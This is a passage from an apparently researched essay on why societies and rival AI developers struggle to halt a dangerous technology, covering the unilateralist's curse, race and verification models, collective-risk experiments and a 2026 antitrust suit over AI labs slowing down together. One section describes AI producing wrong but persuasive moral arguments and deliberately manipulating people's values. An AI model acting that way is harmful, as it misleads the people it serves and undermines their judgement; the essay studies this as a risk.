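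Voluntary halts would then prevent less than a fifth of all ruin. They would still be worthwhile for the societies that chose them, because on the scores above, an 18 per cent risk easily justifies a temporary halt.

How far a society can trust its own judgement about stopping depends on what makes it dangerous. Engineers who have misunderstood a reactor's cooling system may still be able to shut it down when a colleague points out the error, because their mistake doesn't make them less willing to stop, as greed or short-sightedness would. A society that suspects itself of these faults can set limits before the profits become large, and can ask people who didn't build the technology to apply them. Incentives can also keep rivals in a race from stopping, even if each of them judges well.

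Doubt about a society's judgement is a much stronger objection to self-extinction than to milder responses. A society with judgement poor enough to wreck the universe would be a terrible judge of whether everyone should die. If it could make that decision well, it could probably manage a milder response instead.

### Whether anyone can avoid a fate

One objection is that if a prediction of ruin is true, stopping is pointless, and if stopping prevents the ruin, the prediction was false. Ancient philosophers called a version of this the idle argument, in which a sick man reasons that he will recover or die whether or not he calls a doctor. He overlooks the possibility that he will recover because he calls one.

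The objection fails if the forecast is conditional, which it must be if a society has any choice. A forecast that carrying on will lead to ruin can remain true after people stop. An engineer who says that a bridge will collapse under a 40-tonne lorry is not wrong if the council then bans lorries.

Published forecasts often mix the risk of each course of action with a prediction of which course people will take. A forecaster might put the chance of ruin at 90 per cent because she thinks it is 95 per cent if people carry on and 5 per cent if they stop, and that there is only a 6 per cent chance they will stop. Readers who think the risk is 90 per cent whatever they do may give up, although stopping would remove nearly all the danger. If the risk were 90 per cent either way, giving up on a halt would be reasonable. Forecasters should therefore publish the risk for each course of action as well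 as the overall figure.

### When one mistaken judgement is enough

Even if most people judge the danger correctly, one mistaken person or country may be able to decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the benefits. The twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the whole planet.

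If each of N independent actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of ten actors independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. With twenty actors it is 88 per cent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. Averaging many people's independent estimates tends to cancel their errors, but here the decision depends on the most favourable estimate, which tends to get further from the truth as the group grows.

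Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one with the highest estimate of its oil wins and often pays too much. The unilateralist's curse differs in that the mistaken actor is trying to help everyone. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to release them. He reportedly thought a few could do little harm, but rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

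The physicist Joseph Rotblat had even better motives. In 1939, he realised that splitting uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and he resolved to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues. Bostrom et al. say this disclosure set off Britain's bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

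The unilateralist's curse makes the delusion objection far more serious when one person acting alone can cause a catastrophe. If a million people could release a deadly engineered disease, and each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being persuaded to do so by a bad argument that humanity should end, the chance that at least one would try is 63 per cent. Anyone who finds such an argument convincing should ask why so many others with the same power have not acted.

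The opposite problem arises when every actor has to agree, because any one of them can block a good project. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with the Norse god Baldr, whom the ruler of the underworld agreed to release if everything in the world wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed dead. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can similarly block its resolutions. The table compares the rules for ten independent actors who are each wrong 10 per cent of the time.

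| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project fails |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can start it | 65% | Almost never |
| At least six must approve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Any one actor can block it | Almost never | 65% |

*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) shows that the same people can take very different risks as a group depending on how they combine their preferences, so a society may appear reckless or timid because of its voting rule.

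A worldwide halt is exposed to both forms of the curse. One government's mistaken refusal can keep it from starting, as with a jointly controlled off switch, and once it has started, any member may be able to leave. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) observes that agreements between sovereign parties need everyone's signature, but almost all let a single party withdraw. If each of ten governments has a 2 per cent chance each year of leaving by mistake, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one will leave within ten years.

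When an act is irreversible, a power to veto it is much safer than a power to do it alone, because people can propose a blocked project again. But a veto over a halt has the opposite effect, since it lets the dangerous work continue.

### Remedies for the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less willing to start or block a project alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way is to share evidence and arguments before deciding. This can resolve misunderstandings, but it takes time and may be unsafe if the information is what people want to keep secret. People may also still disagree after they have all read the same evidence.

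Actors who can't communicate can adjust their own estimates. A sensible bidder offers less than she thinks an oil field is worth, because she expects to win mainly when she has guessed too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far this caution should go in a model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, and the typical error in judging them is as large as the typical difference between them. If only one person can start a project, she should do so if her estimate of its value is above zero. If any one of four people can start it, each should act only if her estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

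The last remedy changes what people do without changing what they believe, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse, because only one person could then make the mistake. A majority vote is better, since one person's extreme opinion can't settle it. If a vote is impossible, each person can try to predict how it would have gone and act on that.

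*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse applies in full only to naive actors, though people often describe it as a danger for all well-meaning ones. A rational actor notices that her decision matters only if nobody else goes ahead, in which case the others may all have seen something wrong with the project. But she can't always hold back for this reason, because if everyone did, the others' inaction would no longer be evidence against the project. The solution in the essay's model is to act only some of the time.

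Suppose 15 actors can each launch a project alone. The project is equally likely to be good or bad, mistakes in either direction are equally serious, and each actor judges it correctly 75 per cent of the time. If they simply act on their own impressions, a bad project has a 99 per cent chance of going ahead. Rational actors go ahead only about 15 per cent of the time when their impression is favourable. By the essay's formulas, a bad project then has a 43 per cent chance of going ahead, and a good one has an 18 per cent chance of being missed. A majority vote gets either kind wrong less than 2 per cent of the time. Rationality therefore weakens the curse considerably, but voting works much better.

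People only partly allow for the winner's curse. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* cites research in which firms bidding in American federal auctions allowed for it impressively well. But in bidding experiments from 1994, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines, people offered 3.78 on average when a fully rational bid was about 3.00. Where there was no curse, they offered 2.03 when the rational bid was 2.00. They were able to bid sensibly, but they failed to consider what they could infer from winning. Governments deciding about a new technology also get fewer chances to learn than firms that bid every year.

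David Hornbein's essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* (2020) criticises the remedy of a general rule of conformity. Hornbein lists people who did great good by acting alone, including Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved Americans escape, and Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis. He argues that tribal loyalty, punishment of dissenters and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage such people, so the rule would slow progress.

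Bostrom and colleagues concede part of this when they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access presumably thought it wrong. They suggest that history may remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that the curse may have helped in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. A wider vote might also have favoured Ellsberg, since many outsiders would have wanted to read the documents. Hornbein's heroes are good evidence against always obeying the majority, but none of them was risking everyone's survival, and a hundred successes would not make up for one act that killed everybody.

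The curse also matters less where institutions catch mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. She should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to find such dangers. Armstrong thinks extra caution is needed for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, and he places future AI in all three groups.

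A vote also loses its value if people start to think alike. A reader of Hornbein's essay noted that agreement among forecasters means more when they usually disagree, and suggested that people "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". A society considering a halt should therefore protect people who think the danger is smaller or greater than the majority believes, while asking everyone to accept the decision.

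### Whether human values work in new conditions

Even perfect voting would not help if everyone's values failed in the same way. Wei Dai, a computer engineer whose posts from 2018 to 2022 appear in LessWrong's *Human-AI Safety* collection, argues that human values may fail as machine-learning systems do. A program that has learned to recognise animals from daytime photographs may make absurd mistakes with photographs taken at night, and someone who understands the program can fool it by slightly altering a picture. Dai suspects that people judge sensibly only in a small range of situations and often judge badly outside it.

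One of his examples concerns a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. The player has to decide whether she may switch it off, whether saving the game first makes a difference if she never intends to resume it, and whether it matters that identical creatures are living on another computer. Most people have no clear intuition about these questions. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

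AI could quickly create many situations in which people's judgement may be unreliable. It might give people more power than their moral development has prepared them for, or offer them pleasures they can't resist. It might also find moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, even while trying to help. Deliberate manipulation would be even harder to resist, because a manipulator can easily check whether a victim has accepted the new values, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from good advice.

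The usual reply is that civilisation has always developed under this handicap. People whose ancestors lived in small bands learned to run cities, courts and hospitals, and one could have raised the same worry about every earlier technology. Instinct and reasoning also correct each other. If a theory implies that a golden age requires killing a whole class of people, a decent person's horror is an excellent reason to doubt the theory. Dai accepts that this often works, but notes that instinct and reasoning can fail together when people badly want something to be true.

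Dai's argument alone can't justify stopping, because no society has ever had reliable values. But this historical objection depends on the pace of change. Earlier societies usually had generations to notice their moral mistakes, and when one society went wrong, others could see the results. AI might speed up technology much more than moral reflection, or give one group permanent control before anyone could correct its values. Dai's worry is therefore a better reason for slow and reversible change than for ruling out a technology forever or trusting people to adapt.

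The unreliability of human values is an especially poor reason for self-extinction, since a judgement that humanity is worthless would come from those same values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss the related argument that natural selection has shaped at least some human values in ways that make them untrustworthy. This could discredit people's attachment to the survival of their species, but selection also shaped their horror of suffering, which is the usual reason for thinking the species should end.

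### Who should judge the evidence

The people who know most about a technology usually work on it, and they could lose their jobs in a halt. Armstrong describes how scientists responded to criticism of experiments that made flu viruses more dangerous. They relied on internal reviews, on reviewers whose priorities were close to theirs, and on general appeals to the value of knowledge. He thinks it is natural for researchers to defend their field, but doubts that reviews designed for ordinary research can deal with a small chance of an enormous disaster.

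Scientists sometimes say that other people should decide how society uses their discoveries. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, calls this view scientific isolationism. It is reasonable only if someone else is actually judging those uses. When chemists put lead in petrol in the 1920s, governments could not control the pollution, and Armstrong concludes that the designer should have taken much more care.

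It makes more sense to allow for the direction of people's interests than to ignore everyone who has one, which would leave few people who understood the subject. Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an engineer will lose her bonus if it stops. If the project is safe, she says so 95 per cent of the time and raises an alarm 5 per cent of the time. If it is dangerous, she still calls it safe 60 per cent of the time. Her assurance lowers the chance of danger only to about 14 per cent, while her warning raises it to about 67 per cent.

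In 1986, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's boosters warned NASA against launching Challenger. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this case to warnings about AI and notes that the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. When people can't avoid a decision, they have to use disputed estimates, because carrying on is also a choice.

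An invented disaster could seem to justify any sacrifice, even if it were very unlikely, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Even so, some people gain from giving warnings, for example by winning research funds or slowing down a competitor, so their warnings deserve less weight than those of an engineer who risks her job by speaking up.

Courts can examine a safety assessment even if the judges can't repeat the science. In a case like the Large Hadron Collider, a judge could ask who chose the reviewers, whether any of them stood to lose from an unfavourable finding, and whether anyone had checked the main argument for mistakes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* argues that most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the assessment is flawed, so these questions address the main source of risk.

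The choice of voters can also bias the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out anyone who thought it was a bad idea and never acquired the means. If only companies that build advanced AI could vote on halting it, those that had stayed out of the field because of the danger would have no say. A vote among everyone the project would affect is fairer, though less well informed. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

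Even honest decision-makers can act only on problems they understand. In *Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* (2025), Dai argues that company leaders and officials are unlikely to release an AI system while they can see a serious unsolved problem with it, but may well release one whose problems are too obscure for them to notice. Solving only the visible problems could therefore make matters worse by leading them to release the system sooner. His list of neglected problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), ends by suggesting that decision-makers should assume important dangers exist that neither they nor their advisers can see.

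If followed without limit, this advice would make every halt permanent, because nobody can prove that no hidden problems remain. Recent discoveries give some guidance. If independent investigators are still finding new kinds of serious problems every few months, more probably remain, and it is too early to lift the halt. If they have searched hard for several years and found only variations on problems they already understand, the case for continuing the halt is much weaker.

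## Why groups that prefer a halt may fail to halt

Rivals may build a technology even if they have all judged the evidence correctly and agree that it is too dangerous to build yet. The unilateralist's curse requires somebody to make a mistake, but a race can continue without one because each rival is responding sensibly to what it expects the others to do.

### Two rivals who can build or halt

Two rivals, which could be companies or countries, each choose whether to build a technology or halt. If one builds alone, it gains 20 points and the other loses 10 by being left behind. If both build, each gains 5. If both halt, neither gains or loses anything. Whenever at least one builds, there is also a chance d of a disaster in which each loses 100 points, so every outcome except a joint halt is worth 100d less to each rival on average.

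Both rivals prefer a joint halt to a joint race when d, the probability of disaster, is above 5 per cent, because the payoff from racing, 5 − 100d, is then below zero. But a rival that expects the other to halt can get 20 − 100d by building, which is better than the zero it would get by halting until d reaches 20 per cent. If it expects the other to build, building too leaves it 15 points better off and makes the disaster no more likely.

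When the risk is between 5 and 20 per cent, each therefore does better by building, whether or not the other builds, although both would be better off if both halted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each can shorten his own sentence by confessing, but both would serve less time if neither confessed than if both did.

Above 20 per cent, a rival that is sure the other will halt prefers to halt as well, so a joint halt is stable. Unfortunately, so is a joint race, since neither gains by dropping out alone. This is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts his partner goes after the hare. In the example, halting is the better choice only if the chance that the other will halt is greater than

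15 / (100d − 5)

The table shows what each outcome is worth at several levels of risk. A joint halt is always worth 0.

| Chance of disaster | Both build | Build alone | Left behind | Trust needed before halting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 | 17 | −13 | Both prefer to build |
| 10% | −5 | 10 | −20 | No amount is enough |
| 30% | −25 | −10 | −40 | 60% |
| 50% | −45 | −30 | −60 | 33% |
| 90% | −85 | −70 | −100 | 18% |

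Evidence of danger can therefore make a halt possible, and the stronger the evidence, the less the rivals need to trust each other. But the evidence has to convince both sides. If one rival puts the risk at 30 per cent and the other puts it at 10, the second will build regardless, and the first will then build too. Rivals who agree about the risk but differ in how much they will tolerate can also both end up building.

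In this example, each rival will build if it expects the other to, even if disaster is certain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that rivals may go on racing however large the catastrophe. In the example, this happens because one builder is enough to cause the disaster, so a rival gains no safety by dropping out. If a second builder adds more than 15 percentage points to the risk, halting is better even while the other carries on. For instance, if each laboratory has an independent 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a second laboratory raises the total risk from 30 to 51 per cent, and a sensible rival would stay out. If the danger comes from a flaw that both designs share, a second laboratory adds very little risk. Whether a rival should halt therefore depends largely on whether disaster would come from one team's carelessness or from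 the technology itself.

### How rivalry wears away precautions

Rivals who keep building can still decide how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

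A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly becomes a little more likely to win, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when

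s = µ / (en)

or at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger µ increases it, because cutting corners gains little when skill mostly decides the race. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
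| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

*Chance of disaster*

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes these races more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the team in second place, so it takes more risk when the race is closer. Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams but 4.0 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak enough to take risks.

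This model assumes that teams can't halt and that none of them regards a disaster as worse than a hated rival's success. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops both assumptions. Two states choose whether to pause or race. Racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the harm from a catastrophe can outweigh the value of victory. Depending on the figures, both states race, both pause, or they face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does. The leader may also pause while the state behind it races to catch up. A race is most likely when the two are level. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a pause easier, because neither state can be confident that racing would succeed.

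Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more likely because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Such polls show that a government could find support for a halt at home, but they are much weaker evidence about what it expects its rivals to do.

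### Races that last for years

Real developers can watch each other and change speed as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of their top speed. There is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research. After that, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time. Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's.

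The firms can race at full speed, or they can "pace" themselves by staying level with the safety research. If the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is ahead of the safety research, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race isn't.
- In between, either can happen.

The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace, and the upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up when it paces alone. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At 90 per cent, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because firms lose less by waiting for it.

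A high enough risk can end this race even if the firms don't trust each other, which never happens in the two-rival example. Here only the leading firm's technology creates the danger, so a leader that slows down makes everyone safer at once, at least until its rival catches up. But the leader has to slow down early, because if it is already far ahead of the safety research, it would lose too much by waiting for the research to catch up and prefers to keep racing.

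### Paying to avert a shared loss

All these models assume that rivals calculate correctly and care only about their own results. Experiments with people test both assumptions. In 2008, Milinski and colleagues gave each player in groups of six €40 and asked each group to collect €120 over ten rounds. In every round, each player could contribute nothing, €2 or €4. If the group reached the target, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

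Each player started with €40 and would keep €20 after paying an equal share of the target. If nobody contributed, a player could expect to keep an average of €4 when the risk of losing the money was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent. Groups that refused to pay to avert a 10 per cent risk were therefore sensible. But *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) reports that only about half the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent. In the other groups, every member could have expected to keep more money if each had paid an equal share.

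Some later groups did better. In *Cooperative climate action under background risk* (2025), groups collected an average of nearly 122 tokens towards a target of 120, though some groups may still have missed it. Adding a separate risk to the game made little difference. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that sharing feelings and expectations improved results, even in culturally mixed groups. It had no effect on committed free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind.

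### When nobody knows how much restraint is enough

Players in these games knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know it. They divided 400 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If a group bought too few chips, everyone in it lost about €15. The students began by proposing a group target and pledging a number of chips, but neither was binding.

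| What the students knew | Average proposed target | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €15 | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| They needed 150 chips to avoid losing €10–20 | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| They needed 100–200 chips to avoid losing €15 | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| They needed 100–200 chips to avoid losing €10–20 | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

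Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, though uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Suppose a group knows it needs 150 chips and nine students have bought 135. The tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 chips and save herself €15, so the game is a stag hunt. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra €1 chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, because even with the 5-cent payment she gets back only 20 cents for her euro, while the group as a whole gets €2.

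Uncertainty about the threshold also made students less likely to keep their pledges. When the threshold was certain, 98 per cent bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was uncertain, 82 per cent bought fewer.

A little uncertainty about the threshold need not prevent cooperation. With the prices above, the last €1 chip is worth buying if the possible thresholds span fewer than about 16 chips. In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg confirmed that cooperation survives small uncertainty but fails when uncertainty is large, and that behaviour changes sharply between the two. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) reports similar results from other experiments, although people still cooperate more with an uncertain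 threshold than with none.

This makes a halt on AI harder to achieve, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Governments could agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. But a country that slightly exceeded the cap would probably suffer no disaster, so fear of disaster would not keep countries under it. Governments would have to penalize violations themselves.

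### Voting on behalf of people who come later

In the experiments described so far, the people who paid also benefited, but a halt may mostly benefit later generations, who can't repay anyone. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues studied this problem by giving a group of five a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer, the pool refilled for another group of five. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

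When players decided individually, 68 per cent took no more than their fair share of ten, but this was not enough to sustain the pools. Only four of the 18 pools that continued to a second group were intact, and none survived to the fourth. In a second version, every player proposed an amount and everyone received the middle proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end of the game.

Voting helped partly because it allowed a majority to restrain the others. If cooperators always take 10 units and everyone else takes 20, all five players must cooperate to save an unregulated pool. When 68 per cent of people are cooperators, all five players in a group will cooperate about 15 per cent of the time, but at least three will cooperate, enough to win a vote, about 81 per cent of the time. Voting also made people more generous, probably because they no longer feared that others would waste their sacrifice.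 The share of cooperators rose to 88 per cent, enough to win about 99 per cent of votes.

The vote had to bind everyone to work. In a third version of the game, three players were bound by a vote among themselves, while the other two could take as much as they liked. When Hauser and colleagues used the players' choices to simulate 15 generations, 1.5 per cent of pools survived under this partial vote, compared with 84 per cent under the full one. An AI treaty that bound only three of five leading countries could fail in the same way.

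In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (2023), Balmford, Marino and Hauser repeated the experiment online with 415 players and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 88 per cent of the time with voting and 17 per cent without. When players knew only that the limit was somewhere between 30 and 50, the figures were 85 and 23 per cent. Each version had only ten pools, so the small differences between the known and uncertain limits mean little, but the benefit of voting is too large to be chance. A binding vote seems to work even under the kind of uncertainty that led Barrett and Dannenberg's groups to fail, at least when the range of possible limits is fairly narrow.

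Punishment is a weaker remedy. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) found that groups seldom provided for later groups without punishment, and that letting players punish members of their own group was only partly successful.

Voting preserves a shared resource only if most voters care about the people who come later, because a purely selfish voter would choose to use it all up. People's willingness to sacrifice is also limited. In an experiment by Hauser and colleagues, each time the amount a group could safely take from a common pool was cut by ten units, the chance that the pool survived fell by about 15 percentage points.

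### How far students can stand for states

The experiments used small sums. Barrett and Dannenberg's students risked about €15, and the online players could earn a bonus of at most $1. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that larger payments hardly change behaviour in such games, but no laboratory experiment can reproduce stakes like national survival.

Governments also decide on behalf of other people, and the evidence on how this affects cooperation is mixed. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which elected representatives reduced cooperation. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025) cites other experiments suggesting that groups may coordinate better when people delegate their decisions to another person or a computer program.

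Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the results. In 2009, countries agreed to keep global warming below 2°C, then pledged cuts that were almost certain to miss it. Barrett and Dannenberg's students behaved similarly when the threshold was uncertain, but the cost of clean energy or opposition at home could also explain what the countries did. Hauser and colleagues found that more democratic countries have more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income and several other differences. This is weak support for their voting result, because a national election is very different from a vote that binds every country.

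The laboratory voting rule worked because the experimenter enforced it, and states have no such enforcer unless they create a world authority. But they have tools the students lacked, such as trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. In the two-rival example with a 10 per cent risk, a penalty of more than 10 points for building turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 15 makes halting the better choice whatever the other rival does.

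The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how often states would succeed. They are more useful for showing why cooperation can fail even among people who want it, since an uncertain threshold or two players outside the agreement would probably cause trouble for governments too.

### "I stop if you stop"

In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks as the starting point for another model of two firms.

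If two firms each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both can keep their word and carry on forever. To halt, one of them has to stop first, or both have to sign an agreement that takes effect only when both have signed. In a stag hunt, such an agreement may be enough, because neither firm gains by breaking it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm still gains by cheating, so each also needs a way to check on the other.

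Suppose the two rivals have agreed to halt and one secretly starts building again. If inspectors catch it in time, the other resumes too, and both end up in a race. The table gives the lowest chance of detection that makes cheating unprofitable.

| Chance of disaster | Cheating succeeds | Inspectors catch it | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14 | −1 | 93% |
| 10% | 10 | −5 | 67% |
| 15% | 5 | −10 | 33% |
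| Above 20% | Less than 0 | Less than −15 | None |

Verification therefore matters most when the danger is moderate, which is also when governments may be least willing to pay for it or admit foreign inspectors.

Detection must also be quick. AI companies often have internal models more capable than any they have released, so a rival may not learn of a breach for months. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer delay lets the cheating firm build a larger lead before the other can respond. If the risk is high enough, pacing survives any delay. At intermediate risk it can survive only if the delay is below a certain length, and at low risk even the shortest delay is too long.

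*Racing to Ruin* considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If each finds out only after a long delay, both may race until disaster. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. Faster detection can make matters worse by encouraging each firm to wait for the other to stop first, but it helps again once it is fast enough.

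These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge usually makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose their precautions once and can't respond to one another, so a team can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide when to cut corners. A firm that learns its rival has stopped can safely stop too. A good inspection system would therefore confirm that each side is keeping to the halt while revealing as little as possible about how close either was to finishing. In practice, inspectors may find it hard to confirm the halt without revealing how far each side had got.

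### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

Competition law is a further obstacle for companies because it restricts what rivals may agree to. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly supported him the same day. Six days later, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four paying AI chatbot subscribers sued the four leaders' companies in a federal court in California. The subscribers allege that the leaders' statements were part of an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other US subscribers.

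The lawsuit also claims that the coordination began earlier. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the lawsuit cites a July statement in which senior staff at several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The staff had asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development. Supporters of a slowdown would read the statement about competitive pressure as a description of the prisoner's dilemma.

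The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. In the two-rival example, their position would permit a halt only where it is hardest to achieve. When the risk is between 5 and 20 per cent, a company loses by halting alone. When the risk is higher, companies could halt separately if they trusted one another, but they would normally build that trust by talking. Barrett and Dannenberg's students nearly always reached a known threshold, but they had first exchanged targets and pledges, the kind of conversation that gets competitors into legal trouble.

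The plaintiffs still have a reasonable worry. Suppose that halting also saves each rival 8 points in research spending. Both would then prefer a joint halt even if the technology were perfectly safe, since 8 is more than the 5 they would gain by building. An agreement to slow down is therefore poor evidence of danger by itself, and customers can't easily tell a safety measure from a cartel. An independent assessment of the risk could help them do so. Government involvement would not remove the problem entirely. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics fear intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

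Amodei had foreseen the legal difficulty and suggested that the government could issue a narrow waiver for some safety discussions without taking part in them. Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption or new laws to start working on safety. If he means that each company can improve its own precautions, the plaintiffs would agree. But a joint promise to slow down is legally much riskier without a waiver. Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

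## Halts that were tried, from recombinant DNA to frontier AI

Scientists and companies have sometimes halted a promising technology despite these obstacles. Biologists have done it several times since 1974, and AI companies began to do it in 2026. The cases differ in who stopped, what they gave up, how anyone checked that they had stopped, how the halt ended and what it achieved.

### Recombinant DNA

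In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment.

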